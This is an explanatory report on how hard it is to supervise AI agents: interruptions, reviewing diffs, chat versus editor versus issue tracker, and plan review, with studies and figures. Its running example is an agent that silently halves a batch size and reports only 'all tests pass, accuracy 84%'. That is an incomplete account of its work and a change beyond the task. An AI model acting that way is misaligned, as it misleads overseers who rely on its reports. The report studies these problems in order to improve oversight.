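# Interfaces and workflows that reduce the work of supervising AI agents

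## What does supervising an AI agent demand of a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a code repository. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent may search through files, edit them, run programs, read the error messages and try again for minutes or hours before it returns a result. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that its users average 20 hours a week with it. A person still has to set the task, allow or refuse risky actions, follow the agent's progress and judge the result. The supervision load is the time and mental effort this takes, and it grows with the number of agents.

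### A bug and an experiment

Suppose a researcher has trained a program to sort customer emails by topic. Its 91% accuracy turns out to be partly due to a bug that put some of the same emails in both the training and test sets. She asks an agent to fix the bug and rerun the experiment.

A session is one continuous run of an agent on a task, including its exchanges with the user. In this session the agent finds the function that divides the emails into two sets, rewrites it, runs the project's tests and starts the training. The training crashes because the machine runs out of memory. The agent halves the batch size (the number of emails the program processes at once) and tries again, and the training finishes. Accuracy is now 84%. All of these steps go into the trace, the record of the agent's stated reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The trace for a job of this size may have hundreds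 of entries.

The researcher will probably look at something shorter, the diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from a set of files. Here it shows about thirty lines in the function and one in a settings file, where a 64 has become a 32. The agent submits these changes as a pull request, a proposal that someone reviews before the changes join the main code. The note at the top reads "Bug fixed, all tests pass, accuracy 84%."

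That note is accurate, but the experiment doesn't answer the researcher's question. The agent changed two things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the seven-point drop comes from the bug and how much from the smaller batch. To discover the problem, she has to notice one line among thirty-odd or find the crash in the trace, and know enough about training to see why it matters.

### Where the effort goes

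The load of supervising an AI agent has four parts: being interrupted, recovering the context, checking the work and deciding what to do. Distinguishing them helps because a design that reduces one may leave the others unchanged or increase them.

Interruptions come from the agent's questions and from approval requests, which halt the agent until a person allows or refuses a particular action, such as deleting the old results. Agents are bad at signalling which of these can wait. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer who compares this to hearing a request to open a juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. Grouped approvals, automated approvals and better notification rules all aim to reduce both interruptions and approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as they answer many requests, most of them harmless.

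Responding to an interruption takes longer than clicking a button, because the person first has to work out what the agent is doing and why it has stopped. In a 2026 talk, Zack Proser, who works at the software company WorkOS, described context switches as increasingly taxing, according to AI Engineer. The problem predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) noted that operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Dashboards that show many agents on one screen and summaries of an agent's steps are meant to shorten this preparation. Grouping approvals reduces interruptions but can lengthen the preparation, because a person who receives ten requests at once may have to understand ten different contexts.

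People who delegate a lot tend to underestimate the work of checking. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On balance they reported saving time with its model Claude, but some spent significantly more time on the tasks they gave it, partly because they had to understand code they had not written. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could check easily. Summaries of changes are meant to make checking easier, and so are checkpoints, where the agent saves its work and presents it for review before going on.

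The researcher must still decide what to do, which may mean accepting the 84%, asking for another run at the old batch size, or finding a bigger machine. Plan review, in which a person reads, edits and accepts the agent's intended steps before it acts, lets people make some of these choices earlier, while changing course is still easy. It can't cover choices that arise from unplanned events such as the crash. People seem to keep this part of the work. Hamamoto (2026), in *An Introduction to Agent Engineering*, cites Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the planning decisions and the AI made about 80% of the execution decisions.

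### The load at one company

Some of the most detailed figures on the scale of agent work come from Anthropic, which builds agents and uses them heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined usage logs, personnel records, surveys and calendars with interviews of 17 employees. They found that by August 2026, the agents in employees' interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Dominguez (2026) reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit* that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research teams.

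According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary that covers the study's methods, the agent hours in the six-to-one ratio include those of subagents (helpers that a main agent starts). They also include the time that tools take, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. The researchers calculated human hours by multiplying the headcount by 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore means about 240 agent hours a week for each employee, which could come from a few long jobs with many helpers or from dozens of short sessions. The amount of supervision needed would differ a good deal between the two.

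Agents also spend much of an interactive session waiting for a person. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a news article that takes its title from an employee's description of the job, puts this waiting at 80% of elapsed session time. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

The 80% figure is a poor measure of the effort supervision takes, since it includes time when a session is waiting while its owner eats lunch. It is also unclear whether the waiting does much harm, and Hochstein notes that the study has no discussion of whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle time is a poor guide to the quality of supervision too, since an employee who approved every request without reading it would bring it close to zero.

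Measured idle time also depends on what counts as work. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, even though another Claude session approved the plans and merged the features, so no agent had to wait for a person. Blahunka counted builds and tests separately from the model's working time, whereas Wilmers and colleagues counted tool use as part of the agents' working time.

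The estimate of reading time is harder to dismiss. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. According to Hochstein's list of the results, reading a week's output would take a person 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. A week has only 168 hours. At the assumed speed, 424 hours comes to more than six million words per person per week. Nobody needs to read all of it, and the calculation does not measure any reading that people did. But with that much output, engineers must already be judging their agents' work from a small selection of what the agents write, and whether they catch an error depends on whether that selection includes it.

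Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work": writing instructions for agents, planning runs with several agents, setting agents to review one another, and making dashboards to monitor them. One example is an agent that sorts other agents' requests. To measure meta-work, the researchers had an automatic classifier label a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Meta-work's share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein reports that the highest share for any group was 29%, in infrastructure. Dominguez adds that the company's stock of standing instructions for agents grew from some hundreds to 8,500 within a single year. The percentages are shares of sessions, classified from one-line summaries, so they do not translate into hours of the working day. Some of this meta-work consists of building interfaces that should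 lighten supervision, so an estimate of the work such an interface saves should subtract the work of making and maintaining it.

Each session may well have become easier to supervise. Anthropic found that in its internal use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. But a person who runs twice as many sessions as before is still interrupted more often, because two sessions at 3.3 interventions each add up to 6.6.

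All of this evidence comes from a company that sells agents, employs people unusually skilled at using them, and has published only aggregate figures. The same kinds of work will probably appear at other firms, but I would not assume the same ratios.

### Effort and catch rate

Workers report that closely supervising AI tires them. The consultancy BCG studied US workers who use AI, and the design firm Big Medium summarises the results from *Harvard Business Review*. Workers whose AI tools needed a high degree of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose tools needed a low degree. Jobs that require close oversight may also be harder in other ways, so oversight may not explain all of these differences. Burnout scores were 15% lower among people who used AI to replace routine work, which suggests that the strain comes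 more from supervising the tools than from using them.

Most designs for supervising agents are meant to reduce that strain. Researchers can measure it by timing the work or with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. Neither method would show whether the researcher in the example noticed the halved batch size. That requires measuring the catch rate, the share of errors or dangerous actions that a reviewer detects. Researchers usually measure it by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, and checking which ones reviewers find.

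A new design can raise or lower effort, and either change can come with a higher or lower catch rate. The table gives an example of each of these four combinations for the pull request with the email sorter.

| | Reviewer catches more | Reviewer catches less |
|---|---|---|
| **Less effort** | The note at the top mentions the crash and the new batch size | The note gives only the test results and the accuracy, and the researcher stops opening the diff |
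| **More effort** | The researcher must compare every setting with the old run | The researcher must tick off forty items and stops thinking about any of them |

Someone who measures only effort cannot tell the two designs in the upper row apart. Both save time and would score well on the NASA-TLX, and users would probably like both. When catching more errors takes more effort, the choice depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Comparing every setting is sensible for a result about to be published but a nuisance for a throwaway test.

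Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when the operator had a computer's help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. Bainbridge also mentions the practice of making operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A low catch rate does the most damage when reviewers have false confidence, meaning they feel sure of a wrong judgment. A researcher who feels unsure about the 84% can ask a colleague or order another run, but one who feels sure after reading a clear, well-written summary will do neither. Experiments can detect false confidence by asking reviewers how confident they are in each verdict and checking whether the verdict was correct.

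### What automation leaves to people

The catch rate depends on the reviewer as well as the screen, and Bainbridge's core argument is that automation changes the reviewer. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including the tasks too difficult to specify. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. That tends to happen in unusual conditions, so the job requires more skill than ordinary operation did. But skill fades without use, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation would not have.

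Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for an operator to judge the decisions of a machine that was installed because it decides better than the operator, since it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

Not all of this carries over to agents. A chemical plant keeps running while its operator thinks, but someone reviewing a pull request can stop to rerun the tests or ask a colleague. The half-hour limit is therefore a serious objection to watching a trace scroll by and a much weaker one to reading a finished diff. The loss of practice applies to both. Some of the employees Anthropic interviewed feared losing the skills they needed to write and critique code. A security engineer there described a proposal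 from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", a danger that only someone with experience would have recognised. These are worries and anecdotes, and the study did not measure whether reviewers were getting worse. In older fields, though, the problem has lasted. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three domains, found that Bainbridge's ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

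Bainbridge thought that if a person must monitor the details of a machine's decisions, better displays are not enough. The machine has to decide by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. For the email sorter, that could mean an agent that stops after the crash, or one that changes one thing per run and needs two runs to finish.

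## Should work be handed to agents in a chat, a code editor or an issue tracker?

How closely a person can follow an agent depends partly on where they hand over the work. The researcher with the faulty email sorter could ask for the fix in her team's chat, in the editor where she writes code, or in an issue tracker, a shared list of tasks, each with a description, a status and a discussion. All three can lead to the same pull request, but she and her colleagues see different things along the way.

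Judging by how current products work, the editor suits jobs that need frequent correction, and the tracker suits jobs that run for hours or involve several people. Chat is convenient when the details of the job are already in a conversation. Studies of outcomes provide little evidence for or against this, because people use the interfaces for different work.

### In a team chat

Suppose she asks @Claude in Slack, a workplace messaging program, to fix the overlap between the training and test emails and rerun the experiment. This starts a session of Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, which is in public beta. According to Anthropic's *How it works*, the agent copies the repository into a sandbox (a temporary, isolated computer in the cloud) and works there. For a longer task, it first replies with a checklist, which it edits as it goes. Slack sends no notification when a message is edited,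 so the thread can look inactive while the agent is working. When it finishes, the agent usually opens a draft pull request and posts the link in the thread.

The checklist is quick to read but leaves out a lot. It could show a tick beside "Rerun training" but nothing about the crash, and she would have to open the pull request to find the new batch size.

The sandbox disappears a few minutes after the agent finishes its turn, leaving only the Slack thread and a transcript that Anthropic stores. The next reply gets a fresh sandbox, so Anthropic advises people with long tasks to have the agent save its work outside the sandbox along the way. The log of the failed training run would also be worth saving, since it explains the change in batch size. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle*, an organisation can set Claude Tag to delete inactive sessions, after 30 days at the earliest.

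An older product, Claude Code in Slack, still serves some individual accounts. It posts status updates and then a summary with buttons for viewing the whole session in a browser and creating a pull request. For this version, Anthropic recommends Slack when the context is already in a discussion or teammates need to see the work, and the web interface for longer, more complex tasks and real-time interaction.

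### In a code editor

Microsoft's *Build with AI in VS Code* describes two places to work with an agent in VS Code, the company's code editor: a Chat view beside the open files, for working on code together, and an Agents window, for delegating tasks across projects. The Agents window combines an editor with a task list, and was added to the stable version of VS Code as a preview in May 2026 (GitHub, 2026). Both places can run Claude, OpenAI's Codex or Copilot, which is made by GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site.

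In the Agents window, the researcher picks her project folder and describes the result she wants and how the agent should check it. According to Microsoft's *Use the Agents window*, she also chooses which actions will need her approval and whether the agent edits her current folder or a worktree, a separate directory with its own branch (a line of changes kept apart from the main code). While the agent works, she can read the conversation and open the diff in a panel. The result arrives on her own computer, where she can run the tests herself or leave the agent comments on specific lines of the diff.

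Here she can see the halved batch size with one click, but she can still miss it. The panel offers several versions of the diff, including one for the whole branch and one for the latest turn. If she asks for a small follow-up and then opens only the latest turn, she won't see the batch size change. Microsoft tells users to review the full change and warns that "A completed response isn't proof that the task is correct."

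Many projects have scripts that run automatically whenever someone commits changes (saves them to the project's history). Commits made with the window's Commit or Create PR button skip these scripts. A team whose script flags altered training settings would get no warning unless someone remembered to run it first, as Microsoft advises.

The conversation with the agent remains as a record, but colleagues may never see it. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, sessions from VS Code start out private. If a developer shares one, people with access to the repository can read the prompts, responses and file changes but cannot steer the agent.

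### In an issue tracker

The researcher can also use GitHub's issue tracker, where she describes the bug in an issue and assigns it to Copilot. According to GitHub, Copilot reacts with an eyes emoji, opens a branch and a pull request, and adds a checklist to the pull request, ticking off items as it makes changes. When it finishes, it asks her for a review. She can then request changes in a comment, which starts a new session with the context of the earlier ones (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent remembers context within the same pull request*, 2025).

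An issue tracker leaves the fullest record of the three. The issue holds the request, the pull request holds the changes and discussion, and each commit message links to the session log. A colleague who wonders six months later why the batch size is 32 could follow the link and find the crash that led to that setting.

Linear, an issue tracker for software teams, works with agents from many companies. When someone delegates an issue to an agent, that person remains the assignee, and Linear's *Agent Interaction Guidelines and SDK* (2025) lets the agent display whether it is working, waiting for input, stopped by an error or finished. Linear's *Our approach to building the Agent Interaction SDK* explains that delegation is separate from assignment because the person will still review the output and answer for it. Linear's *Interaction Best Practices* requires a first response within 10 seconds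 and treats a session as stale after 30 minutes of silence, although the agent can revive it. An agent silently waiting for a three-hour training run would therefore appear to have stalled. The assignee can use these signals to see whether the agent is active, but not whether its work is correct.

These products increasingly overlap. Since July 2026, people have been able to start Copilot from a Linear issue, choose its model and branch, and steer it with comments (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available*, 2026). Linear can also run its own agent in response to events in Slack, for example to sort feedback posted in a public channel. But an integration may lack features of the original product. GitHub offers research, planning and revision before a pull request only on its own website, so people who delegate from trackers such as Azure Boards lose a chance to review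 the plan.

### Steering, absence and company

| | Chat (Claude Tag) | Editor (VS Code) | Tracker (GitHub and Linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering** | Reply in the thread, or press Stop | Write in the session, comment on lines of the diff, or stop the request | Write below the session log or comment on the issue or pull request |
| **Context in view** | The conversation and a checklist | Conversation, files, diff and terminal | Task description, discussion, diff and log |
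| **After an absence** | Thread and transcript remain, unsaved files may not | Local sessions need the computer to stay on | Work continues in the cloud |
| **Parallel tasks** | One per thread | One per session, ideally in separate worktrees | One per issue |
| **Colleagues** | Anyone in the channel can read and steer | Private at first | Visible to people with access to the project |

Even quick steering can involve a wait, because Copilot acts on a new instruction only after its current tool call finishes, according to GitHub. If the whole training run is one tool call, a message about the batch size could sit unread for hours, and the researcher would do better to stop the session. In Slack, Claude Tag acts on replies, but it receives edits to earlier messages only as notes and isn't notified when replies are deleted, so she has to write a new instruction to take back an old one.

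Shared steering also has a drawback. A colleague who knows that the machine has little memory could warn the agent before the crash, but could also tell it to use a smaller batch without realising that this would spoil the comparison. The researcher could at least read either message in the thread.

The agent may also see less of a conversation than the people in it do. When someone mentions Claude partway through a Slack thread, it receives only some of the thread's messages, and none of the replies from other bots. If an automated monitor had posted the memory error there, the agent would not receive that post with the thread. Anthropic advises people to restate anything critical in long threads.

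Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness* says that Copilot sessions in VS Code can continue after the editor closes, as long as a background program keeps running. They can't continue while the laptop is asleep. Cloud sessions avoid this problem in all three interfaces, and GitHub lets a person start one at a desk, redirect it from a phone and finish it in a terminal.

Running several tasks at once is already normal. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests were open at the same time as another one in the same repository. The overlaps were concentrated in busy projects, since only 40.2% of repositories had any. Separate worktrees or sandboxes stop two agents from overwriting each other's files, but the combined changes can still fail, so Microsoft tells users to repeat the checks after combining the changes.

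### What the outcome studies compare

One experiment, reported in *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), comes close to comparing chat with the editor. In spring 2025, 20 students tried to solve programming tasks with two tools. GitHub Copilot worked in the editor and, at that time, suggested code for the student to run. OpenHands was an agent that students used through a web chat, and it could run code itself. The students solved 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. They spent an average of 25.1 minutes on each correct solution with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands.

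Chen and colleagues measured the two times differently, though. For Copilot they counted all the time from start to finish, but for OpenHands they counted only the time when the agent was waiting for the student. With the agent's working time included, OpenHands took 27.9 minutes, so it saves people time only if they can do something else while it works. The tools also differed in autonomy and sometimes in the underlying model, so the result is weak evidence about whether chat is a good place to delegate work. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

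The students got better results with the agent, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, although with so few participants this could be chance. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. The experiment measured whether the final code was correct, but not whether students could tell when it was wrong.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) studied developers who used an agent inside an editor. They sent 269 prompts for 33 issues, about eight per issue, and were satisfied with the final patch in 16 of the 29 issues that they did not abandon for outside reasons. That is a lot of steering for a 55% success rate, and this measure would count a wrong patch as a success if the developer was satisfied with it. Agents have improved greatly since these two studies, so the success rates in them are weak evidence about current products.

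Much larger datasets record what happened to agents' pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) contains 932,791 of them from five agents. The agent's name roughly indicates which interface people used. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), people in this dataset assigned GitHub issues to Copilot and reached Devin through Slack or a web page. They started Codex, Cursor and Claude Code from editors, terminals or other programs.

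Merge rates, the shares of pull requests that projects accept, are weak evidence for choosing between these interfaces. The gap between Codex and Copilot ranges from 10 to 38 points across three studies, depending on which pull requests the researchers select and how they count. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) puts Codex at 83% and Copilot at 45%, which looks bad for issue trackers. But *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 78% and 68% for a filtered set of 7,156 pull requests. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) estimate 74% and 60% in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which covers only popular Python projects and uses a statistical model to adjust for differences between repositories.

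A more basic problem is that the interfaces put human approval at different points. LogicStar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard of agents' activity on GitHub, warns that Copilot opened draft pull requests without approval, whereas Codex created one only after a person approved. Suppose two equally good agents each attempt 100 tasks and get 60 right. One opens a pull request for every attempt, and reviewers merge the 60 good ones, for a merge rate of 60%. The other first shows each diff to its user, who rejects 35 of the 40 bad attempts. It opens 65 pull requests, and reviewers merge the 60 good ones, for a merge rate of 92%.

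In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in about 112,000 pull requests from the summer of 2025. About half of Copilot's pull requests were linked to an issue, compared with 8% of those by people, while Codex's rarely were. Codex's pull requests were merged a median of half a minute after they were opened, which is too short to review much code. Popescu and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have been simpler, or that people had already reviewed the code in the chat. In the second case, the pull request records none of the effort spent checking it.

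The same uncertainty applies to agents' pull requests in general. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that, of the agent pull requests that projects accepted, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve, after controlling for the agent and the size and type of the change. A team's habits may therefore matter as much as its choice of interface. These habits can also change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests. None of these figures measures how often reviewers catch errors, since a recorded review may still have missed a problem like the batch size.

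*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) came closer to a causal estimate by comparing projects that adopted agents with similar projects that had not, before and after adoption. Where an agent was the first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36%. Where developers already had an AI-assisted editor, the rise was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Code complexity rose in both groups, by 35% and 43%. The projects with AI editors were also larger and more popular. The study estimates the effect of adding agents to a project, so it doesn't show where the researcher should hand over her bug.

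The older data may not describe current use. Until March 2026 every Copilot cloud task opened a pull request, but GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced the option to review the diff on a branch first, so some of Copilot's failures will now also be missing from pull request data. The mix of agents has also changed. Claude Code wrote 459 of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's most closely studied subset, about 1%. By 31 October 2026, according to preview figures in Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, 19.8% of all public pull requests were marked as Claude's, and all agents accounted for about 21%.

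None of these studies gave people the same agent and the same tasks through different interfaces, which is what a fair comparison would require.

### When agents fill the tracker

Without such a comparison, the case for trackers rests on the record they keep. An issue outlasts the session, so a person who returns after two days finds the goal, the discussion and the current state in one place, which should make it easier to recover context. Colleagues can also see what someone has delegated and take over. Linear's *Agent platform* keeps delegated issues in the delegator's own list and lets a team write standing guidance for every agent, such as which review process to follow.

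These advantages depend on people being able to read the tracker. In *Bulldozers in the Forest*, the developer paddo (2026) describes a project with an outside vendor in which agents wrote directly to a tracker that everyone could see. It grew to hundreds of tickets, most of them from paddo and paddo's agents, and thousands of discussion threads. Dozens of tickets were cancelled or duplicates, and dozens more had notes saying they had been replaced. Because agents could rewrite a specification in minutes, they did so whenever an assumption changed. With about 150 commits a day, weekends included, Friday's plan was out of date by Monday. Nobody could say whether the project was on track, even though all the information was in the tracker.

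paddo's remedy is to leave the tickets to engineers and agents and to generate short reports for everyone else. A program works out the state of each milestone from the plan, the tracker and GitHub, and a language model only writes the text. A closed ticket counts as a claim until a person confirms the milestone, and "insufficient evidence" is an acceptable status. The first run exposed disagreements between the project's own sources that the full board had hidden. It was also the only run at the time of writing, and nobody outside the team had read the reports.

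This is one team's experience, and it doesn't show that a chat or an editor would have handled the same volume better. The trouble seems to have come from letting agents create tasks as well as do them. The researcher who files one issue and gets one pull request back doesn't have this problem. Linear's agents can do most things that human users can, depending on their permissions, so a team could try letting agents comment and open pull requests while only people create issues. An agent that found a second bug would then have to report it in the pull request, where it would be easier to overlook.

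## Is it better to review the plan beforehand or the result afterward?

Wherever the researcher hands over the faulty email sorter, she can ask to review the agent's plan before it changes any code. She still has to review the result, because some errors, such as the halved batch size, don't exist yet when she reads the plan. Reading a plan takes a few minutes, while checking finished work can take much longer. Whether reading the plan as well is worth the time depends mainly on how often agents misunderstand tasks and how long their results take to check.

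### From a request to an accepted plan

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, has a simple form of plan review called co-planning (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). A person types a task, such as finding all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site. A coordinating agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The person can edit the steps or ask for changes in a message. The agent starts only when the person presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", and a progress bar then tracks the steps. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as small programs, which could include branches and loops, but chose plain sentences because people can read them more easily.

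Coding agents have adopted much the same procedure under the name "plan mode". *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta et al., 2026) surveyed the plan modes of Claude Code, VS Code, Cursor and Cline in June 2026. In all four, the programmer and the agent work out a plan before the agent begins the task. Claude Code and Cursor present clarifying questions on multiple-choice cards and require an answer to each one. Cursor and VS Code keep the plan visible, but most of the tools don't let people edit its steps in place, and most can't run the first few steps and then stop.

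According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), plan files in open-source projects most often contain the steps to carry out, the files to change and the tests to run. For the email sorter, a plan might be to rewrite the function that splits the emails, run the project's tests, retrain the program and report the accuracy.

Developers who plan this way say that it saves them work later. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) spend time on plans so that they have less to review and repair afterward, although they can't always tell in advance how much guidance an agent needs. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reported that a well-structured plan let agents run "for days without interruption". Another, in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), said that code was "a lot less effort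 to review" when it began from one's own specification. These are developers' impressions of their own work, and *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* describes it as still an open question whether plan files improve outcomes.

### What a plan can show

The table lists four ways in which the email-sorter job could go wrong.

| Error | In the email-sorter job | Where a reviewer could first see it |
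|---|---|---|
| **Misunderstood goal** | The agent intends to delete every duplicated email, when the researcher wants to keep each one in a single set | The plan |
| **Missing step** | The plan ends with the tests and has no new training run | The plan |
| **Wrong value** | The agent halves the batch size after the crash | The diff or the trace |
| **Unstated assumption** | The agent counts two emails as the same only if every character matches, so near-copies still end up in both sets | The code |

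The researcher can find a misunderstood goal or a missing step just by comparing the plan with what she wanted. She can also add things she knows and the agent doesn't. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Surface laptop. Looking on Amazon is a reasonable plan, but a person who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can correct the plan in seconds.

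The other two errors could occur even with a good plan. When 12 people tried Magentic-UI, the agent picked Monday prices for one of them despite an instruction to use a weekend day. For another, it looked up aquarium tickets on the assumption that the buyer didn't live in Washington State. A step such as "look up the ticket prices" could lead to either the right answer or the wrong one. A longer plan might reveal the assumption about residence if the agent recognized it as an assumption. But some participants already found the plans too wordy, and Mozannar and colleagues warn that reviewing and editing can take too much effort as the number of steps grows. On three of their four benchmarks, the median plan had only two steps, so the agent made most of its choices after planning.

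The agent may also depart from the plan. In Magentic-UI, a single step can involve many actions, and the agent often did more than the step described. Four participants thought it followed plans faithfully, while three complained that it ignored their changes. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared two kinds of agent. One received a plan and then chose each action as it went, and the other ran on software built to carry out that type of plan. This software raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The paper also notes that an agent can faithfully carry out a plan that doesn't suit the task.

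Plan review can still help with errors that come later if the person uses it to set limits. The researcher couldn't have foreseen the crash, but she could have added "change nothing except the split, and stop if the training fails". If the agent obeys, it asks her about the memory problem. If it doesn't, she can check the diff for changed lines outside the split function, which break the rule. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* gives similar advice: "Write the definition of done before it starts."

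Without such limits, plan review mostly covers decisions that people make anyway. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that people make most of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and leave the agent most of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). An AI classifier read the transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or to Claude.

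Planning and execution are harder to tell apart than these definitions suggest. Changing a 64 to a 32 in a settings file looks like execution, but it altered what the experiment compared, and the researcher would surely have wanted a say in it. If she made every such decision herself, though, she would lose much of the benefit of delegating. Claude took about eight actions per instruction in sessions where people made over 80% of the execution decisions, compared with about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

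### An experiment with flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people find errors that are visible in a plan. The researchers recruited 347 people online and analysed results from 248, excluding those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. Each person completed six everyday tasks with an AI agent in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent's initial plans were flawed for the first three tasks and correct for the other three.

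There were four groups of participants. Two groups could add, delete, rewrite and split the steps of each plan, and the other two could not change the plans. In each pair, one group supervised the execution. They saw every action before it happened and could accept it, comment on it or specify a different one. The other group let the agent run by itself.

The plan for the currency task had a visible error. One step contained two transactions, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Nobody got the right result without being able to edit the plan. Among people who could edit it, 10% got the right result if the agent then ran by itself and 13% if they also supervised it. Although a tutorial had explained the format beforehand, most people either overlooked the flaw or failed to repair it.

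In the travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 3% to 6% of people who let it run by itself got the right result, compared with 22% to 23% of those who supervised each action. Reviewing at the right time helped in both tasks, but most people still missed the error.

Editing also made good plans worse. Experts had rated the three correct plans 5 out of 5, but after editing, the plans' average scores were between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, 95% and 89% of people succeeded in the two groups without editing, compared with 75% and 82% in the two groups with it. Across all six tasks, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

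The participants were also poor at telling which plans to trust. Among those who couldn't edit, only 3% to 21% said they distrusted each of the three flawed plans. Being able to edit made no difference overall, and in every group people's trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time. Those who worked on the plans found the job more mentally demanding and more frustrating. They also felt less confident about the plans but were no better at judging them. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

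A good plan did not guarantee a good result. He, Demartini and Gadiraju looked at 717 cases in which the plan had the highest score, and 235 of them, about a third, still ended in the wrong result. In nearly half of these failures, the agent used the wrong value in an action, much as the email agent did with the batch size. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that was already old in 2025, so these failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. The flaw in the currency plan was specific to a system that allowed one action per step. Participants also had little at stake, because the bonus was only five pence for each good plan and each correct result. People's trust in tidy, plausible plans seems most likely to carry over, because newer models write even more plausible ones.

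### Later tests of shared planning

Kumar and colleagues ran a more recent comparison in February 2026. They built a plan mode for Excel on top of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave 24 people two spreadsheet tasks each, one with the plan mode and one without. Some made a budget and a schedule, and others used data to choose a film and a vacation. People took longer with the plan mode (10.4 minutes versus 8.8) but spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet afterward (1.4 versus 2.2). The finished spreadsheets were similar, and almost everyone was very satisfied with both.

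The agent's questions seem to have mattered more than the plan. People answered 88 of the 99 questions the agent asked before planning, and those answers contained 44% of the requirements they gave. Only 10 of the 24 participants then changed the first plan, and only two edited its steps directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. People who liked to state many requirements at the start preferred to work without the plan mode. None of the tasks had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether reading the plan helped anyone catch a mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have simply accepted the agent's priorities.

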